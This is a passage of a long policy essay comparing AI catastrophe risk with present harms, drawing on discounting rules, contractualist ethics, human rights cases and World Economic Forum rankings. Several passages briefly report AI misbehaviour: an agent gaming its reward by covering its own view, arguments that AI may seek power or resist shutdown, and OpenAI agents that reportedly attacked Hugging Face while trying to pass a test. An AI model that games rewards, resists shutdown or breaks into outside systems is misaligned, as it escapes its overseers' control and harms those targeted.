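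Over all 38 short-range questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with the odds they gave for extinction, so the results don't show that the specialists were right about extinction. AI's unexpectedly fast progress is a good reason to distrust an old forecast that depended on slow progress, but faster progress does not necessarily make AI more deadly. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a more recent forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In March 2026, its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

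### The size of a problem and the value of the next dollar

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of future AI harm, and therefore on the size of the problem, they would still not know what another $100 million could do about it. For example, if one disease kills a million people a year and has no treatment, and another kills 10,000 and responds to a $50 drug, a donor who wants to save lives this year should buy the drug.

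Economists call the gain from the next dollar its marginal value. It usually falls as spending rises, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first. The $5,000 in the example is therefore the price of saving the next lives, and it is unlikely to hold for every hungry person. After helping the people who are easy to reach, aid agencies might have to work behind front lines. If the price rose to $50,000, the same budget would save only 2,000 people, and prevention would break even if it cut the probability by just 1 in 500,000.

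Extra money for prevention could do a lot of good if a young, poorly funded field has useful work that nobody has yet paid for, or very little if the field has no method that works. Competition is another difficulty. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. A grant that makes one company more careful may do little if its rivals overtake it.

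The Delphi study cannot fill this gap, because the researchers did not ask how easily each risk could be reduced. The closest they came was comparing the two scenarios, where safeguards lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, 5,000 times the donor's break-even cut. But the researchers deliberately described the safeguards only briefly and did not cost them, so one expert may have pictured a modest testing rule and another a large public programme. Even if ten points was the right figure for everything governments and companies might do together, it would not show how much the last $100 million contributed.

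### Discounting money and discounting lives

Discounting made little difference to a catastrophe ten years away, but over a century it can change the answer. The UK government has published discounting rules to accompany the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether public projects are worth their cost.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued in February, explains how officials arrived at a standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year:

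- 0.5 per cent for impatience, since people prefer to have benefits sooner
- 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, an allowance for large disruptions that an ordinary appraisal would leave out
- 2 per cent for the wealth effect, since people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will then matter less to them

The wealth effect applies to money, but a person with a higher income does not benefit less from another year of life. The guidance therefore leaves the wealth effect out of the rate for life and health, which lowers that rate to 1.5 per cent.

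The Treasury also commissioned two economists to review the whole approach. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a standard rate of 3 per cent, and the government has since lowered its headline rate to that figure (University of York, 2026). They also recommended ending the separate health rate. Officials would instead give health a monetary value, increase that value by about 2 per cent a year, and discount it at 3 per cent like everything else. Future lives would then lose only about 1 per cent of their weight each year. A donor who discounts lives at a flat 3 per cent, as in the example, therefore gives future lives less weight than British officials would under either method.

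The review proposed an exception for projects that are a kind of "social insurance" because they pay off most when society is in deep trouble. Freeman and Groom mention pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks, and recommend a discount rate of 1.5 per cent for such projects. They reason that help is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe seems to qualify, though a department would have to persuade the Treasury of that.

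Over a hundred years the two rates, which the review would lower in steps after year 30, lead to very different results. A life saved a century from now would count as about 0.08 of a present life at the standard rates and 0.34 at the insurance rates. For a catastrophe that far off, the donor's break-even would be about 1 in 3,900 in one case and 1 in 17,000 in the other. Small errors in the rate also compound, so for effects more than 125 years away the reviewers would drop fixed rates and have officials analyse the effects on welfare directly. (Whether it is fair to give people less weight because they live later is a moral question that no rate can settle.)

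British officials have no ready-made way to compare a famine abroad with a worldwide catastrophe. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (February 2026) defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. It also warns that the usual discount rates may not suit aid projects, because growth and the risk of catastrophe differ between countries.

### When tiny probabilities outweigh everything else

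The main objection to expected loss is that a large enough imagined catastrophe will outweigh any present claim. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would kill everyone, and the donor also counts the 100 trillion people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries. Without discounting, the break-even point drops from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 billion. No forecaster can distinguish a 1 in 5 billion chance from zero. Yet under this rule the donor should let 20,000 people die for the sake of a chance that small, and anyone who could describe a larger future would have a stronger claim on the money. Philosophers call a decision rule with this consequence fanatical.

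With numbers this small, the donor cannot even be sure that the programme helps. For instance, safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems and raise the probability by 1 in 5 billion instead of lowering it.

People who work on AI risk can reply that a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, or even a 0.12 per cent chance, is far larger than many risks that governments already spend money on. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the subject as far-fetched. But the donor is paying for a change in the probability, and $100 million might change even a large risk very little.

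Governments pay for very small changes in risk, such as crash barriers that barely alter any one driver's chance of dying. Across millions of drivers, these changes save a fairly predictable number of lives. But a single worldwide catastrophe either happens or does not, and at the break-even point, the donor who chooses prevention has a 49,999 in 50,000 chance of saving nobody. Measured by expected loss, this gamble is exactly as good as saving 20,000 people for certain, but many people would not consider the two equal.

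### Four replies and their costs

One reply is to ignore any probability below a floor, such as one in a million. This rules out the 1 in 5 billion argument, but the result depends on how spending is divided. The donor's programme, which cuts the probability by 1 in 50,000, would pass. If the donor split it into 100 grants of $1 million, each would cut the probability by only 1 in 5 million, and an official who applied the floor strictly would reject them all. Any floor is also arbitrary, and a society that ignored every risk below it could miss a real disaster.

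Another reply is to stop relying on one estimate and look for a choice that holds up across several. Suppose the donor's advisers offer three estimates of what prevention would achieve:

| Cut in the probability | Relief saves | Prevention saves on average | Shortfall if the donor chose relief | Shortfall if the donor chose prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 19,000 |
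| 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 0 |

A donor who wants the best result under the worst estimate will choose relief, which saves 20,000 people whichever adviser is right. A donor who wants to avoid the largest shortfall will choose prevention, because it could save at most 19,000 fewer people than relief, while relief could save 980,000 fewer than prevention. Both rules sound cautious but give opposite answers. The shortfall rule also depends heavily on the most extreme estimate, and would favour relief if the donor dismissed the adviser in the bottom row. People who adopt such rules need not agree on one probability, but they still have to agree on which probabilities to take seriously.

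The case for precaution starts with the fact that some losses are permanent. Freeman and Groom say that economists can handle extinction and lock-in better with "real options" methods than with ordinary discounting. These methods put a value on being able to change course. A government that delays a risky AI system can still approve it next year, but it may never get another choice if it loses control of one. Delay can therefore be worthwhile if officials expect to learn something in the meantime.

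Some regulators apply precaution more bluntly, by setting a level of risk that nobody may exceed. Saeri and colleagues note that many existing frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger compulsory safeguards. But officials still need a probability to compare with the limit, and for AI that probability is disputed. Precaution can also support relief now, because a child's death from hunger is permanent too, and it can count against delaying AI, because a delay may postpone benefits that would have saved people. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much extinction risk a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth.

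Finally, the donor can split the budget. With $80 million for relief and $20 million for prevention, relief would still save 16,000 people, and that $80 million would stay with relief even if someone argued that trillions of future lives were at stake. If the prevention work turns out to be worthless, the split will have saved 4,000 fewer people than spending everything on relief. If each dollar does as much good as the last, splitting never does better in terms of expected loss than giving everything to the better option. Splitting makes more sense when returns diminish, or when the donor doubts that expected loss is the right measure. Even then, the method gives no basis for choosing 20 per cent for prevention rather than 5 or 50.

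A small first payment for research can be easier to defend. Suppose the $100 million programme has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and would otherwise do nothing. On average it saves 10,000 people, fewer than the 20,000 saved by relief. Now suppose a $10 million study could find out whether the programme works. If it does, the donor would put the remaining $90 million into prevention, saving 90,000 people on average if the benefit shrinks in line with the budget. If it doesn't, the donor would spend the $90 million on relief and save 18,000. Given the one-in-ten odds, funding the study first saves an average of 25,200 people, more than relief alone. This assumes that the study gives a clear answer, which AI safety tests may not do.

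The British rules for comparing projects work much like a split budget. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) says that officials should use benefit-cost ratios, which divide a project's benefits by its costs, only to compare ways of meeting the same objective. They can use a ratio to choose between two feeding programmes, or between two ways of testing AI systems. Ministers have to decide on other grounds how much money each objective gets.

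## Do people suffering now have a stronger claim than people who may suffer later?

Expected loss counts every death equally, no matter who dies or when. Many people think this measure is incomplete, because they feel they owe more to a child starving today than to a stranger who might die in an AI disaster in 2035, even when helping the stranger would reduce expected loss more.

Sympathy for people we can identify can conflict with saving the most lives. Suppose a government could either rescue ten people it knows by name, who will otherwise certainly die, or spend the same money removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of twenty million people. Prevention would save twenty people on average, twice as many as the rescue, but nobody would ever know who they were.

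### Identified and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling described this difference in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many strangers will mail in money. But if hospitals deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more patients die, few people will shed a tear. The girl is an identified victim, someone others know is in danger, while the patients are statistical victims, an unknown few among many who each bear a small risk.

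Schelling was describing how people react, not claiming that the girl's life is worth more. He proposed valuing statistical lives by what people at risk would pay for a little more safety. If each of the twenty million would pay $5 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk, they would pay $100 million in total to prevent twenty deaths, or $5 million per death. He thought that the death of a named person was not this kind of consumer choice, because it also involves anxiety, guilt and a sense of responsibility.

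Jenni and Loewenstein examined four possible causes of people's greater willingness to help identified victims. In their two studies, the most important cause was that rescuers can save a high proportion of the people at risk. The government in the example would save ten out of ten by rescue, but only twenty out of twenty million by prevention. This may explain why people favor rescue, but it hardly justifies the preference, because the proportion depends on how one defines the group. If officials described the ten as residents of a city of a million, the share saved would be tiny, although the ten would be in just as much danger.

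The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named the urge to save the doomed the "rule of rescue". In *Bentham in a box*, Jonsen (1986) compared expensive medical technology to the rope that people throw to someone who is drowning. He had worked with a group assessing a life-saving technology. The evidence suggested that the technology was not worth its cost, but the group decided in its favour because they thought of the patients who would die.

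Jonsen took the imperative to rescue seriously, but feared that it was becoming a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". He also noticed that people feel this imperative only when the choice is explicit. Officials who let patients die through a general budget policy meet much less resistance. This would be odd if the imperative were a sound moral principle, since the patients die either way. *The rule of rescue* (2003), a later analysis of Jonsen's idea, asks whether duty or sympathy motivates it. Sympathy would be a poor basis for a claim of justice, because people feel it for whoever happens to be visible.

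### Justifying a policy to each person

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a better argument for the ten. Under this theory, an act is right only if one could justify it to every person. People can object only on their own behalf, and nobody may add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing other people mild headaches. Ann's complaint is stronger than any other individual's, so she comes first however many headaches there are.

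The theory is harder to apply to risk, because people could object either to the chance of dying or to the death itself. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges a policy *ex ante*, by what each person could expect from it beforehand. Each of the ten can object to certain death, while each of the twenty million can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of it, which is a complaint a millionth as strong. On this view, the government should rescue the ten.

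Scanlon originally judged policies *ex post*, by what would actually happen to people. If the government rescues the ten, about twenty others will die, and each will lose as much as any of the ten would have lost. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon favors saving the larger number, so the government should choose prevention. He has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

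Frick's main argument concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless officials vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Every parent thinking only of their own child would choose the second vaccine. Officials who chose it could later tell even the bereaved that they had done what was best for each child. But about 1,000 children would die, so someone who judges by outcomes would have to choose the first vaccine.

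In the vaccine case, everybody shares the same interest beforehand. The ten and the twenty million have conflicting interests, and Frick uses another example for this kind of conflict. A miner called Jones is trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no future miner has a complaint as strong as his. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick considers a real choice of this kind. The ethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had argued that because all lives have equal worth, there was no moral ground for treating known AIDS patients first if prevention could save more people. Frick disputes that inference.

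Rüger replies that Frick's view makes too much depend on what officials know. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a minor disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is the strongest and the others should bear the injury. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest. Frick's view then favours letting one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury, a kind of trade contractualism was supposed to forbid.

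The government could face the same reversal. Suppose the danger comes from a rare gene that exactly twenty of the twenty million people carry. Before anyone is tested, Frick's view favours saving the ten. Once a test identifies the twenty, the choice is between twenty certain deaths and ten, so Frick's view favours prevention, even though nobody's physical condition has changed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a related difficulty. People who judge only by prospects cannot explain why the unlucky victims of a useful but risky practice deserve compensation, since the practice was in their interest beforehand.

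Judging by outcomes need not mean acting as if the average result were sure to happen. In the mine, Rüger calculates, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that prevention would save two or more people, so he doubts that someone who judges by outcomes must abandon Jones. In the government's case, if the twenty million risks are independent, the chance that more than ten people would die is about 99 per cent. The case for prevention is therefore much stronger there, unless the risks are linked:

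| What the government knows | Judging by each person's prospects | Judging by who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the twenty million faces a separate one-in-a-million risk | Rescue the ten | Choose prevention |
| A test has revealed which twenty people would die | Choose prevention | Choose prevention |
| There is a one-in-a-million chance that all twenty million will die together | Rescue the ten | Rescue the ten, if the likelihood of the outcome counts |

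A worldwide AI catastrophe resembles the bottom row, though many experts give it much higher odds than that row shows. Road deaths and most public health risks are closer to the top row. A contractualist who wants to put prevention before rescue can therefore justify crash barriers more easily than AI safety.

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska offers people who judge by outcomes another reason to favour identified victims. Contractualists owe a justification to actual people, and the government knows that the ten exist and would die, but may not know that a predicted victim is an actual person. This argument is stronger when applied to a single improbable catastrophe than to twenty million separate risks, where somebody will almost certainly die.

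On its own, however, Frick's view gives known victims implausibly high priority. It implies that a government should save one person from certain death rather than remove a 3 per cent chance of extinction for all eight billion people, which equals an expected loss of 240 million lives. Frick accepts that the view sometimes "goes too far". If 1,000 future miners were at risk and twenty could expect to die, he would leave Jones unrescued, counting the overall loss of life as a further moral reason. Rüger objects that a theory contributes little if it must be supplemented whenever it gives the wrong answer. But adding this further reason also shows that a contractualist can put the ten first without thinking that they must come first however great the loss to others.

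### Is being at risk already a harm?

Some philosophers think that exposing people to a risk harms them even if nothing happens. Rowe sets out their arguments in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* before rejecting them. Claire Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one leaves them worse off. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone reduces their autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, a walker has lost a safe route even if he never goes that way.

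If either is right, careless development of dangerous AI may already have harmed people alive today, and they could complain about it before any disaster happened. The malnourished child would have this complaint as well as her complaint about hunger, and for AI there would be little distinction left between existing and possible future harm.

Rowe objects that a risk cannot by itself interfere with anyone's interests. Suppose that Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice, and pulls the trigger. She believes she has loaded one bullet in six chambers, but it is a blank. If the risk is only Beth's degree of belief, it exists in her mind and cannot make Adam's life worse. A similar problem arises if the risk is an objective fact. Suppose that a lottery machine will fire a gun at Adam if ball 13 comes out, and someone who can predict the draw perfectly knows that it won't. Adam's guardian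 would pay nothing to remove the risk after learning this, so Rowe concludes that the chance itself does no damage.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires. If the housemate finds out, she may lose sleep, buy a lock or move out. Those are harms, but they come later and might never happen. Bowen argues that the risk itself is either never a harm or a harm in only a few cases. The risk still plainly matters morally, so its importance must come from something other than harm. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, makes a related point about regulation, arguing that risk in the statistical sense, meaning how often a harm occurs among similar people, gives officials no moral basis for setting priorities.

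Rowe's objection seems convincing, but much of the complaint about AI still stands. He accepts that Beth wrongs Adam even though she doesn't harm him. In the same way, a company could wrong people by risking their lives without their consent. They could demand that it stop or take precautions, though they would have a weaker case for compensation, which the law usually gives only for harm. The complaint is also against whoever imposes the risk, so an AI developer could answer it by paying for its own safeguards, without taking money from food aid.

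### Does it matter when people live?

None of these arguments implies that people matter less because they live later. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a century later. The child's injury is no less serious because she was not yet born when the glass was left there. A distant harm may deserve less weight for other reasons, such as being less likely or easier for future people to treat, but its date alone does not seem to justify this. The British Treasury's discount rate includes 0.5 per cent a year for impatience. At that rate, a death in 500 years would count as about a twelfth of a death today, merely because it happens later.

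Longtermists build on this argument. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, meaning a century or more from now. Their main estimate is that there will be a trillion trillion future lives. They suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would then do as much good on average as saving a trillion lives. The same $100 spent on mosquito nets would save about a fortieth of one life.

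Contractualists can reject this conclusion without discounting the future, because the sum consists of tiny improvements in the prospects of enormous numbers of people, none of whom gains much. The philosopher Emma Curran has argued that long-term programmes of this kind usually give future people only very weak claims, whether one judges by prospects or by outcomes. With extinction, it is also unclear who could complain about never having existed. Greaves and MacAskill can reply that a theory indifferent to whether humanity has a future leaves out something important, since few people would regard extinction as bad only for the last generation.

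Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether the danger is real. He points out that even if power would help an AI system reach almost any goal, it does not follow that the system will seek power, let alone keep seeking it until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

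Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems faulty goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples come from simple systems and fall far short of a willingness to sacrifice humanity. He also examines a mathematical argument that AI systems will tend to resist shutdown, which rests partly on counting how many possible sets of values would favour staying switched on. He replies that what matters is how an agent learned its values. Most rearrangements of his own values would have him harm an old woman rather than help her across the road, yet it is not mere luck that he would help her.

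Thorstad concludes that if the danger is less likely than longtermists suppose, work on problems such as poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive. This is sensible, but he criticises only particular arguments about power-seeking, and people could still cause a catastrophe by misusing AI. A lower probability also makes little difference when the estimate counts a trillion trillion lives. If the estimated benefit fell a thousandfold, $100 would still save a billion lives on average.

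Some of Thorstad's evidence is also weak. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds, but a system's answer to such a question may be a poor guide to what it does. The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the dispute either, because those agents were trying to pass a test and did not seek lasting power over people.

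Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism. If a catastrophe killed most of humanity ten years from now, roughly six in seven of the victims would be people already alive today, at current birth rates. The experts in the Delphi survey described earlier gave their odds for only the next five years. A two-year-old who survives malnutrition this week would be twelve when such a catastrophe struck. Someone who cares only about people now living therefore has reason both to help her now and to reduce the later risk.

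### What human rights law requires

Human rights law gives people claims against states, and courts have had to decide how close a danger must be before a state has to act. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the pupil and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people from someone's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost on this point because the court was not satisfied that the police should have known of such a risk.

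This test would cover the ten if a criminal were threatening them, but not the twenty million. Among existing harms, it covers violence with a known target, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her. It could cover a harm involving AI if police learned that someone was using AI to plan the murder of a particular person. A general forecast of loss of control would fail the test. Most hunger would also fail, because it is rarely a crime against a victim the authorities could identify in advance.

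The European Court of Human Rights has recognised a wider duty on states to regulate and supervise activities that are dangerous in themselves. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby, two years after experts had warned the authorities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court found a violation of the right to life, although nobody could have named the victims beforehand. Running AI agents that can break into outside companies might also count as dangerous in itself, especially now that some agents have done so, but a court would have to accept the comparison. The European court has no jurisdiction over the United States, where OpenAI is based.

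The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right to be free from hunger, and a victim need not show an immediate risk of death. States may realise many of the treaty's rights gradually, as their resources allow. But the UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 1999 that a state violates it by failing to provide at least the minimum needed to be free from hunger. A state that says it lacks the resources must show that it has made every effort to provide that minimum. The committee also said that food should be accessible to both present and future generations.

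This right clearly covers the malnourished child, and it supports acting on a forecast that more people will soon go hungry. It covers harm from AI only when that harm affects access to food, for example if a government's faulty software cut off a family's benefits or a cyberattack stopped deliveries. The right is hard to enforce, because a hungry child usually has no court that can make a distant government, or her own, pay for treatment.

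The European Court of Human Rights went furthest towards protecting people from a long-term danger in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual members complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the individual complaints because none of the four had shown intense enough exposure and a pressing need for personal protection. But it allowed the association to sue, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The country had missed an earlier emissions target and had not set an adequate limit on its remaining emissions.

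The ruling covers both the heatwaves that already kill older people and the worse heat to come. The judges recognised that later generations would bear a growing burden, though the state's legal duties were to people now living. By analogy, citizens might argue that a state with no serious rules for containing advanced AI has failed to protect them. However, the court stressed the special features of climate change and relied on strong scientific evidence about its causes and effects. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose expert contributors still disagree about whether loss of control is plausible.

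## What changes when AI is put on the same list as hunger, lost rights and authoritarian rule?

Governments and international bodies often put very different dangers on a single list. One of the best-known lists is in the *Global Risks Report 2026* from the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The Forum asked people in its network about 33 global risks, including AI, shortages of food and water, and the erosion of human rights.

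The Forum used 1,302 responses. About 38 per cent of respondents worked in business, 24 per cent in universities and 10 per cent in government. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America, and fewer than 6 per cent lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where hunger is most widespread.

### How AI came 8th, 30th and 5th in one survey

The Forum first asked people to choose the one risk most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation, which means countries using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against one another, came first with 18 per cent of the answers. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth with 4 per cent, or about 50 people.

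The Forum also asked people to rate the likely severity of every risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. AI averaged 3.50 over two years, which put it 30th out of 33. Over ten years it averaged 5.28 and came fifth.

AI came 8th for 2026 but 30th for the next two years, even though a crisis in 2026 would fall within both periods. Much of the gap probably comes from how the Forum counted. A small group with a strong opinion can lift a risk up the first list but has little effect on the second, which uses averages.

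Suppose 100 people consider AI and pollution. Four choose AI as the most likely crisis and rate its severity 7, while the other 96 rate it 3. Everyone rates pollution 4, but nobody chooses it as the most likely crisis. AI gets four more votes than pollution, but its average severity is 3.16, below pollution's 4. The actual results for pollution follow this pattern, as it ranked 24th as the most likely crisis, with about 1 per cent of the choices, but ninth for severity over two years.

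The two questions also differ in that the first is about which crisis is most likely, and the second is about how bad the impact will be. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable but would kill billions has to combine both beliefs into one score, and the Forum gave no rule for doing so. An average score of 5.28 is therefore neither a probability nor an expected loss.

AI's rise from 30th to 5th is better evidence of what respondents believe, because the method was the same for both periods. No other risk rose as many places. But respondents expected almost every risk to become more severe over ten years, and ranks can make small differences look large. Geoeconomic confrontation came 19th over ten years, 14 places below AI, but its score of 4.57 was only 0.71 points lower.

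The World Economic Forum suggests that AI came only 30th in the two-year ranking because respondents saw its risks as fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. The scores cannot show which explanation is right. If respondents were thinking of AI when they rated misinformation, which came second, then AI's rank understates how much they already worried about it.

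The data are also old for a subject that changes this quickly. The Forum collected the responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025, about ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ranks quoted in late 2026 therefore reflect what people thought before that year's main evidence existed.

### Rights, food and surveillance in the same tables

| Risk, as the Forum names it | Likeliest crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
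|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms | 7th (4%) | 8th | 16th |
| Natural resource shortages (food, water) | 14th (2%) | 17th | 6th |
| Censorship and surveillance | 28th (1%) | 14th | 15th |

The erosion of human rights fell from 8th to 16th in the ranking because other risks, including AI and several environmental ones, overtook it, not because respondents expected rights to recover. The World Economic Forum reports that they expected only one risk, geoeconomic confrontation, to become less severe.

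Food and water shortages moved the other way, ranking only 17th over two years, although 645 million people were hungry in 2025. One reason may be that the Forum defines the entry in terms of supply, as a shortage of food or water for people, industry or ecosystems, with causes such as overuse of resources, climate change and poor infrastructure. Many people are hungry because they cannot afford food or because a war keeps it from reaching them. A respondent thinking of Gaza might have scored armed conflict highly instead, and one thinking of a poor family might have chosen inequality or inflation.

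The survey has no separate entry for hunger or authoritarian rule. Respondents could express concern about authoritarian rule through the erosion of rights, which the Forum classes as a societal risk, or through censorship and surveillance, which it classes as technological. Coups come under armed conflict.

A problem divided like this gets fewer votes when people can choose only one risk. Censorship and the erosion of rights together received about 5 per cent of the choices, roughly the same as an economic downturn, which came sixth. The division matters less when people score every risk separately, which may partly explain why censorship and surveillance came 28th by votes but 14th for severity over two years.

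The AI entry is very broad and overlaps with others on the list. The Forum defines it as the intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This covers harms ranging from a faulty decision about one family's benefits to human extinction. But a respondent might have counted fake videos under misinformation, facial recognition under surveillance, and jobs lost to automation under lack of economic opportunity.

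AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking does not show how many respondents feared loss of control. The Forum's chapter on AI is mainly about unemployment, people losing their sense of purpose, and military mistakes. It calls loss of control the "ultimate threat to societies", but describes it mostly as a slow transfer of power as AI systems take over work from people.

The Forum also asked which risks would lead to others. Each respondent was given ten risks at random and picked up to five likely consequences of each. The Forum's map of the risks around AI includes censorship, the erosion of rights and inequality, but not shortages of food and water. The respondents apparently saw a closer connection between AI and lost freedom than between AI and hunger, although the map leaves out links that fewer than a quarter of them made.

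### What the labels do

"Erosion" and "decline" suggest something already happening, while "adverse outcomes" suggests something still to come. Respondents could therefore see lost rights as a present problem and AI as a future one, even though automated systems have already helped officials discriminate.

The Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would do widespread damage, but some of the conditions it lists already exist. Its entry for inequality, for example, covers present disparities and persistent poverty. Respondents rating inequality had to estimate how much damage an existing condition would do, while for a loss of control over AI they also had to judge whether it would happen.

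"Erosion" also describes a trend rather than a level. A respondent who took the label literally would give a high score to a democracy in decline and might overlook people under a stable dictatorship, whose rights are far weaker.

The Forum did not test other wordings, so it is hard to know how much the wording mattered. A label that describes something already under way does not guarantee a high rank, since "decline in health and well-being" came 31st over two years and 28th over ten. Still, a government would have learned much more about how respondents compared hunger, dictatorship, discrimination by automated systems and loss of control of AI if the survey had listed each separately.

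### Do only rich countries worry about AI?

People sometimes dismiss fear of AI as a luxury for countries that have solved more basic problems. The Forum has some evidence on this from a separate survey. Between March and June 2025, it asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies which five of 34 listed risks were most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years.

AI came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, and second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia. It was among the top five in 20 economies. Eleven of these, including Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda, are not high-income by the World Bank's classification. AI did not make the top five in Britain, Canada, France or Japan. When results are averaged by region, it ranked highest in South-Eastern Asia, where it came fourth.

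These results are strong evidence that business leaders outside rich countries also worry about AI. They do not show that people in Ghana fear the loss of control that worries many AI researchers. A lack of jobs and economic opportunity ranked first there, and executives who chose AI may also have been thinking of jobs. A survey of executives also cannot show what a farmer or a street trader would have chosen.

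The same country lists contain few of the existing harms discussed so far. Food and water shortages were among the top five in only four economies: Mauritius, Morocco, Pakistan and Zambia. The erosion of rights appeared on five lists and ranked first in Tanzania. Censorship and surveillance did not appear on any list.

This does not show that AI does more harm than hunger. Executives are rarely hungry, and those in repressive countries may be reluctant to criticize their government even in a survey. Executives may also describe hunger in other words. In Yemen, which has one of the world's worst hunger crises, food shortages were not in the top five, but inflation came first, and rising prices can leave people unable to afford food.

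### Extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war

Other lists group AI with very different problems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

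Governments already spend heavily to prevent both of the other dangers, even in years when neither occurs. Few people would call nuclear arms control a waste because there was no nuclear war last year. The statement therefore puts AI beside risks for which the case for prevention is familiar and does not depend on counting current victims.

The evidence for the three dangers differs, however. Pandemics have happened many times, so epidemiologists can roughly estimate how often to expect one. Countries have never fought a full-scale war with nuclear weapons on both sides, but nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities and their effects are well understood. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, and researchers disagree about how it would happen. Efforts to prevent nuclear war are a good precedent for trying to prevent something that has never happened, but that doesn't mean an AI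 catastrophe is as likely as a nuclear war.

The signatories mentioned extinction only in connection with AI. They therefore compared the worst thing AI might do with a pandemic and a nuclear war, which could be terrible without killing everyone. They also gave no probability and did not rank the three risks. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000 could sign the same statement as someone who put it at 1 in 5, and either could still believe that feeding hungry children should come first.

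### Guterres's three existential threats

On 16 September 2026, six days before world leaders met in New York, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named three "existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News story republished by Global Issues.

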